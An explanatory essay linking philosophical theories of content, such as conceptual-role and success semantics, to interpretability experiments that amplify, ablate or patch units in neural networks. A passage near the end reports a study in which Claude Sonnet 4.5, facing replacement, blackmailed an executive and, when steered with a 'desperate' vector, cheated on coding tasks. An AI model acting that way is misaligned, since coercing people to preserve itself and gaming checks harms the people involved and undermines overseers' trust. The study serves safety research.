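# Use-based theories of content and intervention experiments on neural networks

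## What does it mean to say that a unit represents something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes down what it learns, and training produces a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. Much of the field's work is labeling parts of the network. A researcher might conclude that one part represents cats, the French language, or the Golden Gate Bridge.

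Researchers often conclude that a unit represents something by intervening on the network. They change a number inside it, let the rest run as usual and watch the output. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says that if amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats, or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. This natural inference makes assumptions, easy to miss, about what makes an internal state be about one thing and not another, a question philosophers have argued over for decades. One family of theories ties a state's content to what the system does with the state. It includes conceptual-role semantics, on which a state gets its content from its part in inference and action. If some theory of this kind is right, the cat experiment may bear directly on content; otherwise, it shows that the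 unit has an effect, and perhaps little more.

### Units, directions and features

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. At every position in the text, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after any given layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can also add something to it.

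The numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input are called activations. Some belong to neurons inside the network's layers, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A list of $d$ activations is also a vector $h$ in a $d$-dimensional space. For any direction $\phi$ in that space, the projection $\phi^\top h$ is a single number that measures how far $h$ extends along $\phi$. A "unit" can therefore be either one neuron or a direction that a researcher treats as one variable.

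Directions matter because single neurons are hard to label. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes a 2020 description of an image-classifier neuron that responded to cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model encodes $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, and too few dimensions for all the features' directions to be at right angles to each other. The directions can still be at *nearly* right angles, in which case each neuron contributes to many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

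To look for the directions, researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a learned matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The result, $z$, has many more entries than $h$, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ that should be close to $h$. The features are these columns, each of which is a direction in activation space.

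In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for a middle layer of their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, their largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time, while the residual stream had somewhere over 10,000 numbers. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though the researchers used Claude itself to interpret them. One feature responded mainly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

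The same network can yield different feature dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders with the same design and training data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. A larger dictionary may split one feature for "bank" into separate features for investment banks and river banks. A feature for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed that case. A feature is therefore a proposed carrier of a concept, and its presence in a dictionary does not show that the network itself uses that direction as a single variable.

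### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

Researchers use the word "feature" ambiguously, both for something inside the model, as when they write that later layers contain features, and for something in the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction that philosophers have long drawn between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. When a direction in activation space represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content.

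Because vehicles and contents are distinct, researchers can ask which contents a model represents and, separately, which of its internal states carry them. An intervention can do much to answer the second question and still leave the first open. A researcher may know exactly which direction she is amplifying without knowing whether it represents cats, pets or cat-shaped things. To choose among these, she needs what philosophers call a theory of content, an account of what makes a state represent one of them and not another.

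The meaning of "this unit represents cats" depends on which sense of "representation" is used, and machine learning has a weak one. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that the word often just means "intermediate activation" in this field, so any internal state counts. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the most permissive version, in which any non-constant function of some data represents that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. This is fine for many engineering purposes, because one can compare and improve encodings without asking what they are about. But it makes a claim like "this unit represents cats" very easy to satisfy. A single cell in the visual cortex would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture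 all at once, because it correlates with all three.

The thin sense also doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches left for a cup on her right. Her internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so by a purely informational measure there is no error, even though her visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is.

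Harding wants the thicker sense of representation, in which a state can be incorrect, because explanations of a model's failures often depend on it. In her hypothetical example, BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One proposed explanation is that BERT misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. This may be false, but it makes sense only if some state inside BERT could stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Roughly, in her account, a state is incorrect when it causes later parts of the system to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

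Not everyone includes the possibility of error among the tests for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Chalmers suggests that it is more a condition that a good theory of content should meet than a principle for working out what a given state represents. These disagreements are about where the requirement belongs, and they do not justify the thin sense of representation, which cannot account for error.

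### Looking upstream and looking downstream

Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of content. According to the information principle, a state represents X when it carries information about X, which he explains as correlating with X under the relevant conditions, possibly those of evolution or training. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. The use principle concerns a state's effects rather than its causes. According to this principle, a state represents X, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

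Each principle corresponds to a research method. Some researchers collect the inputs on which a unit is most active and label the unit "cat" if those inputs are mostly about cats. Others alter the unit and observe how the outputs change, as in the cat example. Many do both. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron whose activation is high whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and which shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. Their definition of a feature requires its activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it.

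When the evidence from information and the evidence from use agree, few would dispute a unit's label. But they can disagree, and then it matters how much either can establish alone. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither information nor use is enough for a complete theory. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts, but often leaves it indeterminate which of several contents a state has.

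### Why correlation alone seems too weak

The best-known objection to relying on information alone goes back to Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, restate it using the example of a state that is normally caused by dogs but is also caused by a horse in poor light. The natural description is that the state means "dog" and is mistaken when a horse causes it. But if a state's content is whatever causes it, the content is "dog, or horse in poor light", and the state is correct in both cases. Any apparent mistake can be reclassified as correct in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

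The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Smoke means fire in the sense that, given the right background conditions, where there is smoke there is fire. Meaning of this kind cannot be false, so thoughts and sentences, which can be false, must have meaning of another kind. Some philosophers understand "carrying information" in the first sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that misrepresentation would then be impossible if every state that represents something as being so also had to carry the information that it is so, though looser notions of information might avoid this problem.

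One reply is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, in good light and at a sensible distance. This excludes the horse but not the dog's image on the retina, which also causes the state in good light. It also introduces a new candidate for the content, "dog in good light". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews this and other attempts and finds none that is generally accepted.

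Anyone who labels units by their inputs has to decide which activations count as errors. Chalmers mentions that other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature may represent that one bridge and sometimes respond in error, or it may represent bridges of a certain look and always respond correctly. A longer list of activating inputs will not decide between these, because each new input fits both descriptions. Some idea of what the feature is *for* would help. Baker and colleagues make this point with people who see faces in electrical outlets. Judged by correlation, the brain area involved represents "face or outlet". If its task is to pick out other people, its response to the outlet counts as an error.

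Another weakness of correlation is that a network may contain information and never use it. Researchers look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing with intervention in an image model they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. The model divides the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each patch at every layer. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the vector of a patch containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced that vector with the one from a picture with a different count, the model's answer did not change. In the thin sense, those vectors represent the count. But if no later part of the network uses them, they could never cause a wrong answer,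 and it is hard to see what it would mean for them to be incorrect.

Language models show similar mismatches. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had answered incorrectly, and a probe still recovered the right answer from the last layer 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the counting result, since the right answer may have had some influence on the output but less than another answer had. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. Intervening had its largest effect at just one of those layers, which could not be identified from the probe's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a probe's success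 need not track the information's importance to the task, by removing probe-identified information from models, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

Intervention tests whether a state affects the network's output, which correlation leaves out, but Huang and Chang's results for the middle layers suggest that this isn't always enough to show what the state represents. Probes did poorly in those layers, but transplanting vectors changed the network's answers. When the vector for a shape in a two-shape picture was put into the same place in a one-shape picture, the answer changed from one to two. That could mean that the vector represents "two". But when they took the vector for a rectangle from a three-shape picture and put it into a picture where the rectangle stood alone, the answer rose from one to two and never reached three. The vector affects the count, but this effect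 doesn't settle whether it represents a number, the presence of other shapes, or some intermediate quantity with no everyday name. When does a state's effect on a network's output show what the state represents?

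## How do researchers amplify a unit, and what do they see?

Huang and Chang's transplants changed the network's answers but left it unclear what the transplanted vectors represented. Transplanting is one of several ways to intervene on a unit, and researchers use them to answer different questions. In each case, they compare the network's output with its output without the intervention.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write this comparison as an "indirect effect":

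$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. The unit has the value $z_1$ when left alone and $z_2$ when a researcher sets it, and "do" marks a value imposed from outside. Amplification, ablation and patching differ mainly in the choice of $z_2$.

### Changing an activation

To amplify a direction $v$, researchers add a multiple of it to the activation vector $h$:

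$$h' = h + a \cdot v$$

The number $a$ is the strength, and a negative $a$ suppresses the direction. The new vector still depends on the input because it contains $h$. Researchers observe what changes when the vector extends further along $v$ than it would from the input alone.

Researchers get $v$ in several ways. They can take a column of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, or average the activations on texts that involve a concept and subtract the average on other texts. They can also start from a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron in a language model's feedforward layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Amplifying a neuron therefore also adds a multiple of a direction. They found that, in models with public parameters, these vectors steered behaviour about as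 well as trained methods.

Clamping sets a sparse-autoencoder feature to a fixed value $c$ instead of raising it by a fixed amount. The autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ never matches $h$ exactly, so researchers first record the error. They then replace the feature's activation $z_f$ with $c$, decode the edited list $z'$ and add the error back:

$$e = h - \hat{h}$$

$$h' = W_{\text{out}}z' + e$$

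Because the decoder only adds up weighted columns, this simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's column. Clamping is therefore also an addition, but its size depends on the input. It adds the full $c$ where the feature was inactive and nothing where the feature was already at $c$. The experiment asks what the model would do if the feature were equally active on every input.

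Keeping the error matters because autoencoders can miss much of the variance in a model's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that its autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of that variance. If the researchers had passed on only the edited reconstruction, they could have lost up to 35 per cent of the variance while trying to change one feature.

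Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a neuron, researchers set the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. For a direction $v$ of length one, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Ablation tests whether the output on a given input depends on the unit. Amplification can't show this, because adding a direction might make a model talk about cats even if the model never relies on that direction when it talks about cats unprompted. Seeing that a unit is active doesn't show it either. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much ablating it changed the output.

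Patching gives the unit the value it takes on a different input $x^*$, so that $z_2 = z(x^*)$. If the output moves towards the output for $x^*$, the unit carries some of the difference between the two inputs that affects the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call patching an interchange intervention and note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that it only uses values the network reaches on actual inputs. Amplification can go beyond those values, so researchers have to decide how much to amplify the unit.

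### Choosing the strength, the layer and the position

Researchers measure the strength of an intervention on different scales. Templeton and colleagues measured it in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results typically required activations outside the range they had observed. They suspected this was because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, whereas they changed only one at a time. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

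The right strength also varies between features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamped features in Google's Gemma 2 9B at 20 values from 100 to 575 and generated 20 responses at each. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the user's instruction and including the intended concept. Jørgensen and Hansen combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low, so a strength did well only if it introduced the concept without ruining the response.

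If a researcher tries 20 amplification strengths and reports the best, some of the apparent success is due to the search. Jørgensen and Hansen dealt with this by choosing the strength on some of the responses and scoring it on others. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which suggests that amplification does more than turn up something the model was already doing.

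Researchers usually choose a layer based on theory, compute requirements and trial. Templeton and colleagues chose a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They used the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the feedforward layers, so the autoencoder took less compute to train. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma, in the second half of the model, and then tried it on layer 17 to see whether it would work in an earlier layer.

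Both teams clamped features at every token position. This shows what a feature does to the model's behaviour in general, but not where in the text the feature matters. Intervening on only a few tokens can show this, with the untouched tokens serving as a comparison.

### A unit with opposite effects

Even in a network small enough to check by hand, an intervention can be easy to misread. Geiger and colleagues describe one that takes two pairs of items and reports whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both differ. Psychologists have used this task to study abstract thought in infants and animals. In a version adapted from theirs, the inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and four hidden neurons compare the members of each pair:

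$$H_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$H_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad H_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The sum $d_1 = H_1 + H_2$ is therefore $|x_1 - x_2|$, which is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it differs. Likewise, $d_2 = H_3 + H_4$ is $|x_3 - x_4|$. The output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2))$$

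where $y = 0$ means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". If only one pair differs, $y$ is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. If both differ, the expression inside the ReLU is $-1.98$, so $y$ is 0.

Suppose that the second pair is equal, so that $H_3$ and $H_4$ are both 0, and a researcher sets $H_3$ to 1. This raises $d_2$ from 0 to 1. What happens to the answer depends on the first pair:

| First pair | $H_3 = 0$ (untouched) | $H_3 = 1$ | $H_3 = 300$ |
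|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $y = 0$, yes | $y = 0.01$, no | $y = 3$, no |
| Different | $y = 0.01$, no | $y = 0$, yes | $y = 1.01$, no |

Setting $H_3$ to 1 changes "yes" to "no" in one case and "no" to "yes" in the other, so $H_3$ does not consistently promote either answer. The indirect effects on $y$ are $-0.01$ and $+0.01$, which average to zero, the same as for a unit that has no effect.

Yet $H_3$ plays the same role in both cases. When it is 1, the rest of the network computes what it would compute if the second pair differed. A researcher could discover this by varying both the first pair and $H_3$ and comparing the results with a simple description of the task in terms of $d_1$ and $d_2$. Geiger and colleagues make such comparisons precise with causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on a network have matching effects. They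 assign the content to $H_3$ and $H_4$ together, because $H_3$ detects only one of the two ways the second pair can differ.

The last column shows what happens when the amplification is much too strong. If the first pair differs and $H_3$ is 300, then

$$y = |1 - 300| - 0.99(1 + 300) = 299 - 297.99 = 1.01$$

and the answer goes back to "no". For any value of $H_3$ above 199, the network answers "no" whatever the first pair is. A researcher who tried only large values would see a perfectly consistent effect and might conclude that $H_3$ represents "no". But on real inputs $H_3$ is never anything except 0 or 1, and its consistent effect at 300 comes from pushing the network's arithmetic outside the range in which it works.

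Ablation can also mislead here. $H_3$ is 1 on four of the sixteen possible inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.25. On the four inputs where it is 1, setting it to zero flips the answer, but setting it to its average changes nothing, because a $d_2$ of 0.25 is already large enough for the network to treat the pair as different. When the second pair is equal, setting $H_3$ to zero changes nothing, but setting it to its average flips the answer. A report that ablating the unit had no effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what value the researchers substituted.

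### The sentiment neuron and GAN Dissection

Researchers were overriding single neurons before today's large language models existed. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.3 per cent correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier that used all the units.

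Radford and colleagues then held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text. One value produced favourable reviews and the other produced unfavourable ones. The "sentiment neuron" is close to the ideal case, in which a unit's causes and effects suggest the same label. Sentiment is also unusually easy to notice in generated text, because whether a review is favourable affects its wording almost everywhere. A unit like $H_3$, whose effect reverses with the context, would have been much harder to find by reading generated text.

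*GAN Dissection*, published by David Bau and colleagues in 2018, used a similar approach with images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell apart from real ones. Bau and colleagues looked for units whose activity coincided with a kind of object in the generated images, then turned those units on or off. When they turned off a group of tree units in images of churches, trees disappeared and the generator filled in the buildings behind them. Turning on door units added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but not to the sky.

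The result is more informative because no doors appeared in the sky. Units that simply added a door-shaped patch would have done so anywhere. Later layers combined the units' activity with information about the surroundings, so the effect depended on whether a door made sense in that location.

Mueller and colleagues treat the 2017 and 2018 experiments as the first hints of the current wave of causal research on networks. They credit Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach in a 2020 study that scored neurons and other components by causal importance. As models grew, researchers moved from single neurons towards directions and learned features. This shift led to the best-known amplification experiment so far.

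### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. Anthropic reports that the unmodified model, when asked about its physical form, usually said it had none because it was an AI. With the feature clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. It also mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any question, even when it was irrelevant. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up.

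The experiment tested the label because the researchers had named the feature by looking at texts in which it was active, then changed it in conversations where it was inactive. The effect could have been unrelated to bridges. In a similar experiment, they clamped a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

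But the feature doesn't ordinarily cause the behaviour that made the demonstration famous. It is also active when Claude reads about the bridge in a normal conversation, and Claude doesn't then claim to be the bridge. The demonstration is good evidence that the feature is related to the Golden Gate Bridge, but weaker evidence about how the model uses the feature at normal levels of activation.

A less famous experiment in the same study comes closer to showing a feature's role. One feature was active on many kinds of mistakes in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a correct program for adding two numbers and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, and the model predicted an error message. They then gave it a faulty version and clamped the feature to minus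 five times its maximum, and the model predicted the sum the program would have produced without the fault. When they added a prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly.

The visible effects were an error message, a number and a repaired program, but in each case the model continued as though the code did, or did not, contain a mistake. This resembles the constant role of $H_3$, and it is more informative than if the model had only started producing text about errors. The study presents these as individual examples, though, and doesn't report how often the same interventions would work on other programs.

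### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues published a more systematic experiment in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the most advanced models when they began. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the stories.

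To test whether the resulting vectors affected the model's choices, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465 and the fraud scored 583. The more strongly an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

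These correlations could have arisen even if the vectors had no influence on the choices. The researchers therefore steered half of the activities and left the other half alone. They added an emotion vector in the model's middle layers, only at the tokens that described the steered activities, at a strength of 0.5 relative to the average length of the residual stream's vectors at each layer. They repeated this for each of 35 emotion vectors.

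Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been level with another would beat it about 77 per cent of the time after the "blissful" change and 15 per cent after the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched that vector's original correlation with the scores ($r = 0.85$). This is much stronger evidence than one striking conversation, because the unsteered activities provide a comparison and the earlier correlations predicted 35 separate results.

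The experiment doesn't show that each vector represents the particular emotion in its label. It measures only whether an activity becomes more or less attractive, and vectors for pleasant emotions other than "blissful" also made activities more attractive. The "blissful" vector's effect on preferences could therefore show that it is related to pleasantness without showing that it represents bliss rather than joy.

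A better test would check whether a vector affects its own emotion and not others. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports such a test on models that handle both images and text. The researchers derived vectors for six emotions from images and added them at the positions where a model processes an image. In one set of runs, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 5.34 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.55. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the matching emotion's log-probability by 4.94 and raised that of the others by 1.32. The researchers also added random vectors of the same length, which helps separate the effect of a particular direction from that of disturbing the model at all.

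The emotion vectors in Claude affected more than its choice between descriptions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Claude study, describes a test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

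The effect of the "anger" vector also depended on its strength. A moderate amount made the model blackmail more often, but a large amount made it reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who measured only the blackmail rate at high strength could have concluded that the vector made the model less aggressive.

In another test, the model had to write programs under constraints that it could not meet honestly. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often. Sometimes its reasoning contained no emotional language and read as calm and methodical. In those cases, the researchers would have missed the vector's effect if they had looked only for words about desperation.

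## Why might what a state does settle what it means?

The model cheated after researchers added the "desperate" vector. This supports the vector's label only if acting as a desperate person might act is related to representing desperation. On theories that follow the use principle, it is, but these theories differ over which effects matter, and so over what a researcher learns by amplifying a unit.

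Tree rings show why use might matter. They carry information about the tree's age, and a person can count them. But Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, only a probe read the totals in the final-layer vectors of Huang and Chang's counting network.

### The rules for "and"

Conceptual-role semantics, which ties a state's content to its part in inference and action, owes much to Wilfrid Sellars. In the 1950s he compared using a language to playing a game, in which people move from what they perceive to sentences, from sentences to other sentences, and from sentences to actions. Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thought. His account of "and", which appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, is probably the theory's most convincing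 example. It concerns a concept $C$ that joins two thoughts, $P$ and $Q$, into a third:

$$P,\ Q \;\Rightarrow\; C(P,Q)$$

$$C(P,Q) \;\Rightarrow\; P \qquad\qquad C(P,Q) \;\Rightarrow\; Q$$

The first rule, called introduction, lets a thinker infer the joint thought from the two separate thoughts. The other two, called elimination rules, let the thinker infer each separate thought from the joint one. If logical concepts get their content entirely from reasoning, then a concept expresses "and" if a thinker finds these steps immediate and obvious when using it.

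Suppose the rules never lead from true thoughts to a false one. Then introduction guarantees that $C(P,Q)$ is true whenever $P$ and $Q$ are both true, and elimination guarantees that it is true only then. This is the truth table for "and", and it is hard to see what else the word's meaning could include.

Both kinds of rule are necessary. "$P$ or $Q$" satisfies the introduction rule, since it follows from $P$ and $Q$ together, but neither $P$ nor $Q$ follows from it. "$P$ and $Q$ and $R$" satisfies the elimination rules but does not follow from $P$ and $Q$.

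If a researcher amplifies a state in a network and the network then accepts both $P$ and $Q$, she has tested only elimination. Unless she also checks for $R$, the state could mean "$P$ and $Q$" or "$P$ and $Q$ and $R$". To test introduction, she would have to leave the state alone, give the network $P$ and $Q$, and see whether the state becomes active. Even in the example that suits use theories best, a state's role includes what causes it, and amplification overrides those causes.

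A role can also include effects that look quite different. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes the role of an internal sentence meaning "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". It tends to produce the conclusion that Felix is an animal when combined with "Felix is a cat", and the conclusion that he is not a cat when combined with "Felix is not an animal". If the question is whether Felix is an animal, it prompts a search for whether he is a cat. Like the hidden neuron $H_3$ in the matching network, this state has no single characteristic output, so a researcher who amplified it in one context would find one part of its role.

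Harman thinks the basic use of symbols is in calculation, and communication is secondary. Someone adding a column of figures uses numerals without telling anybody anything. By this standard, getting a model to mention cats by changing a unit is fairly weak evidence about what the unit means, because mentioning cats is closer to communication. The experiment on Claude's code-error feature provides stronger evidence, since changing the feature altered the result the model predicted for a program.

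Logical words may be a special case, but Block gives a scientific example in an encyclopedia entry. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. None of these terms has a definition that uses only words from outside the group. If meaning were separate from use, it would be puzzling that students can learn what the terms mean just by using them.

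### Short-armed and long-armed roles

The word "cat", unlike "and", picks out things in the world, and rules for moving between thoughts seem less able to explain how it does this. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth follow the same internal rules for the word "water", but each uses it to refer to the liquid on her own planet.

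Block accepts this but thinks that the duplicates still share an aspect of meaning. If their trousers catch fire, both think "water puts out fires" and jump into the nearest swimming pool, and the same explanation seems to apply to both. He calls a conceptual role "short-armed" if it includes nothing beyond the skin. On his two-factor theory, meaning consists of a short-armed role and a separate relation to things in the world. The duplicates share only the first factor. "Cicero" and "Tully" are the reverse case. The names refer to the same man but have different roles in thought, so a person can believe that Cicero made speeches without believing that Tully did.

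The second factor also helps answer an objection from Jerry Fodor. If the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to check whether a certain sentence occurs in a certain library book, the question would be about a book, not Napoleon. Block replies that a conceptual role was never supposed to determine by itself what a sentence is about.

Harman prefers a single factor with "long arms", meaning that a concept's role extends into the world. The role of the concept *red* includes its part in perceiving red objects, and the role of *danger* includes its effects on action. Block doubts that this is really an alternative to a two-factor theory. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and, not knowing the difference, radios home that she is surrounded by water. If her concept's role includes whatever she is perceiving now, her message is true. Harman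 thinks it is false, so he says that the role involves the substance she refers to in normal contexts. Block suspects that a role extended this way contains a theory of reference under another name, which would make the disagreement merely verbal.

The choice between Block's and Harman's theories affects how much research on neural networks has left to find out. A researcher can measure part of a unit's short-armed role by amplifying the unit and reading the model's text. On Block's theory, she could measure all of that role and still not know what the unit refers to. On Harman's, she would also be missing part of the role itself. Whether a language model's states are connected to actual cats, and not only to text, is also disputed.

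### Actions that succeed

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if its actions, such as leaving the caterpillars alone, are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea in 1990 into a theory known as success semantics. Its central principle connects belief, desire and action:

> A state $B$ is a belief that $p$ if, combined with any desire $D$, it tends to cause an action that would fulfil $D$ if $p$ were true.

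Suppose a robot's internal state sends it to the kitchen when it wants to find a cat, and keeps it out of the kitchen when it wants to avoid cats. These are opposite actions, but both succeed if the cat is in the kitchen. On a use-based theory, the state is therefore a belief that the cat is in the kitchen. If the cat is upstairs, both actions fail, so the theory allows beliefs to be false.

The principle also needs Ramsey's "only if", because the content has to be what success requires and nothing more specific. An action that would succeed if there were a cat in the kitchen would also succeed if there were a black cat there, but that doesn't mean the robot believes the cat is black.

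On this theory, how the belief that a cat is nearby affects behaviour depends on what the agent wants. Amplifying the belief should make an agent approach if it wants a cat and leave if it doesn't. A unit that makes a system seek out cats whatever else it wants looks more like a desire. The theory also requires an aim to measure success against, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. If its aim is to predict how a text continues, Claude's code-error feature fits the theory fairly well. Clamping the feature made the model predict an error message for a correct program. That prediction would have been right if the code had contained an error, so the model failed in the way that a false belief would make it fail.

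This risks circularity, because success means fulfilling a desire, and the natural way to say what a desire is for mentions beliefs. Whyte tries to avoid this by starting with basic desires. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that led there. Eating cherries does this for a desire to eat cherries, but eating convincing imitations may do it too, even if the person wants only real ones. Whyte therefore considers what would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. But it seems impossible to say which improvements are relevant without already knowing what she wants. A language model with fixed weights raises a further problem, since nothing reinforces its behaviour while it runs. A defender would have to look for its basic desires, if it has any, in its training.

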